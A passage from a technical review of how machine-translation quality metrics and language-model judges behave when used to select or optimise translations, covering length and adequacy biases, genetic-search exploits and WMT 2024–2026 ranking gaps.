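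The second experiment is closer to what a search does, because it compares translations of the same source. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five rephrasings of each translation. They kept the two that scored best under the reference-based MetricX, if the scores were close but not nearly identical. Two bilingual annotators then compared each pair, and the 1,759 pairs that both judged equal in quality made up the test set. The table shows how often each metric scored the shorter translation higher, with ties counting as half. A metric with no length bias would be at about 50%.

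| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, reference-free | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| XCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Each direction has roughly 900 pairs, so chance alone can easily move a figure by 3 points. The clear results are that CometKiwi favours shorter translations into English, MetricX-24 favours shorter ones from English, and Gemini favours longer ones in both directions. CometKiwi's preference was strongest from Japanese to English, at 75.7%. The two smaller language models had no clear preference, although they failed to produce a usable score for many of the longer texts.

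These preferences can affect an ordinary best-of-N search, since samples for the same input vary in length. A 60 to 40 preference between two equally good translations is modest, but it matters more in a large pool, which is likely to contain an unusually short candidate. Zhang and colleagues compared only pairs, so their experiment doesn't show how much shorter the selected texts would be.

They trace the first effect, the drop as passages grow, to MetricX-24's training data, which contains few long translations without errors. Larger versions of the metric were no better. As a test of this explanation, they trained a version to predict errors per unit of length. To get the final score, they multiply its prediction by the length of the translation:

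$$\text{predicted errors}=\text{predicted errors per unit of length}\times\text{length}$$

This reduced the drop for passages of more than three segments, and the metric's agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original version's. But the correction may not remove the bias towards shorter candidates. If two paraphrases have the same predicted error density, the longer one still gets a worse score after the multiplication. A reference also weakens the length effect without removing it, but none is available during a search.

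### Adequacy and fluency

A translation can be strong in adequacy (how well it conveys the source's meaning) but weak in fluency (how well it reads), or the reverse. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) split WMT's MQM errors into adequacy and fluency errors in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* to find out which group metrics weigh more heavily.

In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent. CometKiwi-22 scored the more adequate system as better in 72% of these pairs, and the reference-free MetricX-24 in 66%. That doesn't prove that the metrics undervalue fluency, because the more adequate system had the better total human error score even more often, in 86% of cases.

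A second comparison is more relevant to search because it uses different translations of the same segment. Shayegh and colleagues took pairs with equal fluency scores and measured how much the metric's score changed per point of adequacy, then did the reverse for fluency. The total human score changes about equally with a point of either, since it is nearly the sum of the two. CometKiwi-22's score changed more than twice as much per point of adequacy as per point of fluency, and MetricX-24's about 1.4 times as much. A search using CometKiwi-22 would therefore tend to accept less fluent wording for a smaller gain in adequacy than human raters would require.

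The selected texts can still be inaccurate. When Kovacs and colleagues selected translations with a reference-free MetricX, accuracy errors increased. A metric can respond strongly to most errors of meaning and still miss the ones that a search finds.

The way researchers test metrics may help preserve the imbalance. The systems in WMT's data differ more in adequacy than in fluency, so a metric that focuses on adequacy does well in the tests. Shayegh and colleagues corrected for this by building artificial systems from the existing translations. One system has the most adequate translation of each segment, another has the second most adequate, and so on. They built a matching set for fluency. On this balanced test, the largest CometKiwi fell from first to seventh place among 13 metrics in ordering pairs of systems.

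### Errors that need a stronger search

A search that can change individual words finds much stranger errors. Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, applied a genetic algorithm to 150 Czech sentences, with English as the target language. For each sentence, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take 20 translations from beam search and 20 random samples, and copy each one 50 times to get a population of 2,000.
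2. Score every text with the chosen metric, which serves as the fitness function.
3. Choose parents for the next generation. Each text competes with two others drawn at random, and the best of the three becomes a parent.
4. Pair the parents. With a probability of 10%, cut both texts at the same random position and swap the parts after the cut. "He went to see them" and "I saw my house", cut after the first word, become "He saw my house" and "I went to see them".
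5. Mutate the results by replacing about one token per text at random, and occasionally adding or deleting one.
6. Repeat from step 2 for 300 generations and return the text with the highest score.

The replacement words come from the original candidates, a dictionary translation of the source, or a general list of English words. A full run scores about 600,000 texts per sentence, many of them duplicates. Processing 150 sentences took five days on one graphics card, with COMET and COMET-QE together as the fitness function.

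Jon and Bojar optimised chrF, BLEU, COMET and COMET-QE, separately and in combination. They evaluated the results with metrics the search had not used, mainly UniTE, a learned metric from a different team than COMET's. The table shows some of their results. The reference-based metrics in the combination used the initial candidates as stand-in references, as in MBR decoding.

| Selection | COMET-QE | BLEU | BLEURT | UniTE |
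|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most probable candidate) | 0.244 | 30.1 | 0.707 | 0.300 |
| Best of 40 under COMET-QE | 0.384 | 29.5 | 0.714 | 0.327 |
| Genetic search on COMET-QE, with dictionary words | 0.555 | 13.2 | 0.602 | 0.032 |
| Genetic search on COMET-QE, with any English word | 0.551 | 16.7 | 0.535 | −0.326 |
| Genetic search on COMET-QE, COMET and BLEU | 0.420 | 29.5 | 0.717 | 0.395 |

The first three rows show what happens when the same metric is optimised harder from the same starting candidates. Picking the best of 40 candidates by COMET-QE raised BLEURT and UniTE slightly, although human raters in the 2022 study disliked translations selected by COMET-QE alone. Genetic search raised COMET-QE much further but ruined the translations. Adding COMET and BLEU to the objective prevented this. Compared with reranking on the same combination of metrics, genetic search raised UniTE for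 43% of the sentences and lowered it for 35%.

The search on COMET-QE turned "Model was killed by chef", a correct if clumsy translation of the Czech, into "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which raised the score from 0.28 to 0.64. The search often added rare adjectives and invented names, and usually dropped the punctuation. Jon and Bojar could not tell whether COMET-QE gives higher scores to longer texts or to more specific ones. Some changes are easier to overlook, as when "the US" became "Scotland" in a long sentence about travel warnings.

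When genetic search could use any English word, COMET-QE rose while UniTE fell for 142 of the 150 sentences optimised on COMET-QE, but COMET rose while UniTE fell for only 57 when the search optimised the reference-based COMET. Both metrics agree about equally well with human ratings of ordinary translations. The search on COMET used the real reference, which suggests that the reference ruled out many of the worst texts.

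Best-of-N would almost never find the "molluscan stalkier" sentence, and QE-fusion couldn't build it from ordinary candidates. Genetic search finds such texts because it can insert any word and ignores the generator's probabilities. Training can also produce them. Yan and colleagues (2023) trained a model against BLEURT and found "universal translations" that score highly under it.

Huang and Baldwin, in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, seem to report the opposite weakness. They damaged translations by changing words and characters, and found that BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET tend to penalise the damage more than people do. The two findings are compatible, because a metric can score most damaged texts too low and still overrate a few, which a search for high scores then finds.

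Newer versions of COMET seem more resistant to over-optimisation. Jon, Popel and Bojar (2023), in *CUNI at WMT23 General Translation Task*, repeated the genetic search on the same 150 sentences, giving equal weight to a reference-based and a reference-free metric. With the 2020 versions, BLEU fell from 30.1 to 25.1 and BLEURT barely changed. With COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22, BLEU rose to 31.7 and BLEURT from 0.707 to 0.731. They suggest that the newer metrics handle invented content and unexpected words better. However, they never optimised CometKiwi alone, so the reference-based metric may have prevented some of the damage.

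They also used genetic search in their entries to the 2023 competition, with an objective that combined COMET-22, CometKiwi-22, BLEU and chrF. In the English-to-Czech entry, 21.7% of the submitted sentences were not in the original pool of candidates, compared with 35.1% in the Czech-to-Ukrainian entry.

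## What public translation competitions show

The genetic-search entries from 2023 were submitted to WMT's general translation task, a yearly competition that evaluates the same translations with metrics and human raters. Teams translate unseen texts, and the organisers add translations from online services and general language models. In 2024 and 2025, the organisers first scored all the translations with metrics, then used those scores to choose which systems people would rate. They based the official ranking on the human ratings.

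If a system has over-optimised a metric, it should do better in the automatic ranking than in the human one. Comparing the two rankings is therefore a natural test, and it covers more languages than the rating studies described earlier. But the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the systems differ in their models, training data and prompts as well as in how they select translations. A drop from the automatic ranking to the human one can therefore have many causes.

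### 2024: first on every automatic list

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report the results for 11 language pairs in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Their automatic ranking averaged a reference-based version of MetricX with a large CometKiwi model. They chose metrics with different architectures and underlying models to limit the bias of each.

Unbabel-Tower70B, a translation model from the company Unbabel, came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. Human raters placed it among the winners in eight pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine. The organisers think the automatic and human results probably differed because Unbabel selected its translations by MBR decoding with COMET and the automatic ranking used a metric from the same family, which would be metric interference.

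The comparison has no ratings of the same model without MBR decoding, so it doesn't show how much of the system's lead in the automatic ranking came from selection. Winning eight of 11 pairs is still a strong result. The automatic ranking overstated how consistently the system beat its rivals, but nothing here suggests that selection made its translations worse.

### 2025: a broader automatic ranking

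The next year, the organisers combined five metrics: the larger CometKiwi, reference-based MetricX and XCOMET, and two prompted judges that work without references, one built on GPT-4.1 and the other on Command A. If $x_s$ is system $s$'s average score under one metric, its rescaled score is

$$z_s=\frac{x_s-\text{median}(x)}{\max(x)-Q_{25}(x)}$$

Here $Q_{25}(x)$ is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. Using it instead of the minimum keeps a few terrible systems from squeezing the good systems' scores into a narrow range. The organisers then averaged the five rescaled scores and converted the result to a scale on which the best system gets 1.

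When Kocmi and colleagues published this preliminary ranking, they warned that it might favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding. They explained that using more metrics only partly addresses this problem, because learned metrics tend to agree with one another and some teams had already optimised their models against prompted judges.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the human ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, had ranked first in the automatic evaluation in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human ratings, reaching the top group in 14 pairs. For English to Japanese, Shy-hunyuan-MT fell from first in the automatic ranking to seventh among the machine systems in the human ranking.

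This is the most prominent gap between the two rankings, but it provides little evidence about test-time search. The organisers suggest it may have arisen because the team trained the model with XCOMET and a prompted judge as rewards. They add that other systems also dropped, and that at least some of these had used metrics in training or reranking.

The next table shows the average number of places each of eight systems moved from the automatic ranking to the human one. It covers the ten language pairs in which people rated all eight, and the rankings include only the machine systems that people rated in each pair.

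| System | Selection with metrics | Average move | Pairs up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | None | Up 4.8 | 9 / 0 |
| Algharb | QE and MBR | Up 2.2 | 8 / 2 |
| Wenyiil | QE and MBR | Up 0.8 | 7 / 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | Up 0.3 | 6 / 4 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | Down 2.2 | 3 / 7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | None (trained on metrics) | Down 2.5 | 0 / 9 |
| Laniqo | QE and MBR | Down 3.0 | 0 / 8 |
| Yolu | MBR | Down 3.7 | 0 / 10 |

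Three of the five systems that selected translations with metrics dropped, as the organisers had feared, but the other two rose. One of those two, Algharb, is built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and had the highest score from human raters for English to Chinese, ahead of Claude 4 and the human reference.

The average changes in rank are only a rough guide. A system that starts in first place can't rise, and a system can rise just because others fall. UvA-MT, the University of Amsterdam's 2025 entry, reported no selection step, yet it fell six places for Estonian and rose six for Japanese. The organisers' overview of the systems doesn't specify which metric each team used for selection or how many candidates it chose from, so Algharb and Laniqo may have optimised for very different metrics and to very different degrees.

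### CometKiwi on its own

The pattern is clearer in the scores of a single metric. For English to Czech, five of the six systems with the highest CometKiwi scores used QE or MBR decoding, and the other was Shy-hunyuan-MT. The table compares these scores with those of the GPT-4.1 judge and the human raters.

| System | Selection with metrics | CometKiwi | GPT-4.1 judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
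| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.633 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | None (trained on metrics) | 0.658 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 0.628 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | 0.645 | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| Wenyiil | QE and MBR | 0.645 | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| Claude 4 | None | 0.606 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Algharb | QE and MBR | 0.627 | 85.0 | 76.7 |
| Yolu | MBR | 0.651 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| SRPOL | QE | 0.641 | 76.2 | 67.5 |
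| Laniqo | QE and MBR | 0.643 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

Laniqo scored higher than Gemini on CometKiwi, although raters scored it more than 22 points lower. Over-optimising for CometKiwi or a related metric would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that selection lowered the quality of Laniqo's translations. Laniqo's 9-billion-parameter model might have scored just as badly with raters, or worse, without selection.

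The GPT-4.1 judge ranked these ten systems in almost the same order as people did, but both prompted judges overrated GPT-4.1's translations. Among the machine systems that people rated, GPT-4.1 came second under the GPT-4.1 judge, first under the Command A judge and sixth with people. A judge's preference for its own output can't fully explain this, because Command A is a different model.

In English to Egyptian Arabic, many systems failed in a different way, by writing Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Raters gave Wenyiil's translations 1.4 out of 100 and GPT-4.1's 77.0, but CometKiwi scored Wenyiil higher, at 0.650 against 0.534. This is the same weakness that let Chinese text win in the Icelandic example. The GPT-4.1 judge, whose prompt names the language, ranked the two correctly, but only 11 points apart. Selection may not have caused the error, since Shy-hunyuan-MT didn't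 use it and raters scored that system almost as low. However, selecting with CometKiwi would be unlikely to correct the error.

The organisers also tested whether a system could raise its CometKiwi score by copying the source text, and found that it couldn't. Human references scored 0.55 on average and untranslated copies 0.23, and the score of a partly copied text fell as the copied part grew. A search for high CometKiwi scores should therefore rarely produce a plain copy, though it can produce text in the wrong language or variety.

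These errors also affect the official results. In 2025, people rated about 18 machine systems per language pair. The rest, often more than 20, kept their automatic ranking as the final result, so people might never rate a system that a metric scores too low. For Egyptian Arabic, human raters placed Command A second, but 14 of the 18 systems they rated had placed above it in the automatic ranking.

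### 2026: people rate every system

For its latest competition, WMT (2026) stopped using metrics to decide which systems people would rate, a change that Kocmi (2026) promised participants in the announcement *WMT26 General MT shared task*. WMT planned human evaluation for all but obviously broken systems and decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. To make this affordable, the organisers planned to adjust which translations people would rate as the evaluation progressed. The raters would also compare translations with one another.

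Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the results paper with the subtitle *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. The 2026 competition has no preliminary ranking, so it no longer offers the official comparison between preliminary and final rankings that revealed the gaps in 2024 and 2025.

The metrics competition held alongside it supports the decision. In the results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, CometKiwi-22 ranked whole systems less accurately than even chrF. This may be because so many teams now use CometKiwi to build their systems. In 2025 the organisers supplied CometKiwi-22 scores for the recommended training data so that teams could filter it. But the long test segments could also explain the poor result, and nobody has separated the two effects.

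### Selecting by pairwise comparison

The University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry replaced CometKiwi-style scoring with a tournament. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each produce eight translations by sequential sampling, in which each attempt revises the previous one. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the translations in pairs, with the source text provided, and either chose the better one or declared a tie.

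In round-robin voting, a judge compares each candidate translation with every other, and the one with the best overall record wins. The judge doesn't have to score translations on a common scale, so it doesn't matter if it would give the same text 80 one time and 85 the next.

Language-model judges have a position bias, which means that the order in which they receive two candidates can change their choice. Wu and colleagues therefore run every comparison twice, with the order swapped. Let $S[i,j]$ be 1 if candidate $i$ wins when it comes first and $j$ second, −1 if it loses, and 0 for a tie. Candidate $i$'s score is

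$$\text{score}[i]=\sum_{j}S[i,j]-\sum_{j}S[j,i]$$

If the judge picks whichever candidate comes first, then $S[i,j]$ and $S[j,i]$ are both 1 and cancel out. A candidate gains two points only if it wins in both positions.

For eight candidates this takes 56 judge calls, compared with eight for a metric that scores each candidate separately. Sixteen candidates would take 240 calls, but the team reduced this to 142 by holding a tournament for each model's translations and then comparing each winner with the other model's candidates.

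In their test on the 2025 human ratings described earlier, Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method's full ranking of the eight translations agreed with the raters' ranking. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that a method orders as the raters do minus the share it orders the other way. Random guessing scores about 0%, and perfect agreement scores 100%.

| Method | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
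|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Largest CometKiwi (best QE metric) | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, pairwise | 16.7% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4, pairwise | 20.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pairwise, with reasoning | 23.1% | 30.8% |

If ties count as half right, the best QE metric ordered 52.6% of the Chinese pairs correctly and the best judge 61.6%. For Russian, the figures were 54.3% and 65.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the traditional metrics "completely fail" at this task. The judges are clearly better but still get more than a third of the pairs wrong.

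The raters may have made some of those errors. On texts that all annotators rated in 2025, the correlation between two annotators' scores averaged only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.36 for English to Russian. Wu and colleagues average the scores where several annotators rated a translation, which removes some of this noise, but even a perfect judge would score well below 100% on such data.

Position bias was much weaker in the newer models. For Chinese, swapping the order changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdict in 13.5% of comparisons when it answered directly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdict changed in 51.4%. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the newer model's accuracy, so the team used Gemini 3.5 Flash without it for the final entry.

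The judge probably had a harder task in the competition entry than in this test. The test's candidates came from different systems, whereas a single model wrote all eight candidates in each of the entry's groups, each a revision of the one before, so they probably differed less. The test also compares pairwise judges with metrics that score one text at a time, so it doesn't separate the gain from comparing in pairs from the gain from using a far more capable model.

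A judge used for selection can also be over-optimised. Swapping the order of the candidates only addresses position bias. If the judge misses a changed number or favours padded sentences, it will do so in either order and in every match, and candidates with that flaw will tend to win the tournament. In the Amsterdam entry, the judge also compared its own translations with GPT-5.4's, so any bias towards its own style would affect the result. Selecting from 16 candidates applies only light optimisation pressure, but nobody has tested such a tournament with hundreds.

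A judge that gives consistent scores isn't necessarily safe to optimise against. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* compared its own prompted judge with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of scores for the same translation was 3.3 points over ten runs of the judge and 15.6 points across the annotators. Yet the judge agreed with the experts' preferred translation in only 59.9% of pairs. Seven of the ten annotators agreed with the experts less often than the judge did, even though the experts had based their verdicts on the annotators' scores. Averaging many people's ratings removes much of their disagreement, but averaging repeated runs of a judge doesn't remove a mistake it makes every time.

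### Post-edited and original human translations

For the 2026 competition, some human translators wrote from scratch, while others corrected machine output, which is called post-editing. FACET, a reference-free judge, ranked the two kinds of translation very differently.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026) describe the method in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*. They prompt GPT-4.1-mini three times for each translation. In one prompt, the model compares the translation with the source to find errors of meaning. In another, it looks for language errors in the translation alone, and in the third, it checks whether names and terms stay the same throughout the document. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is the negative of the total severity.

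Post-edited translations had the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, and came first or second in all six language pairs that included them. Translations written from scratch averaged 13.3 over seven pairs, in the middle of the rankings. The two averages cover mostly different language pairs, but both kinds of translation appeared for Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese. In both, the post-edited translation came first and the one written from scratch came 15th.

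Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. Post-edited translations may be better, because someone has polished them, while a translation from scratch is closer to a first draft. Or the judge may give higher scores to translations that follow the structure of the source, as corrected machine output does, and lower scores to the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. They had no human ratings with which to decide between the two.

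The 2025 results lend some support to the second explanation for two languages. That year, raters scored the human translations into Icelandic at 87.5, almost ten points above the best machine system, and also ranked the human translations into Estonian first. A year later, FACET ranked the from-scratch translations eighth for Icelandic and ninth for Estonian. But the texts, translators and systems had all changed, and machine translation may have caught up.

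If the second explanation is right, it matters more for search than for ranking. A system that chose its output with a metric biased towards literal translations would tend to discard free ones, even when a reader would prefer them. Another reference-free metric with the same bias would also score the literal translations higher.
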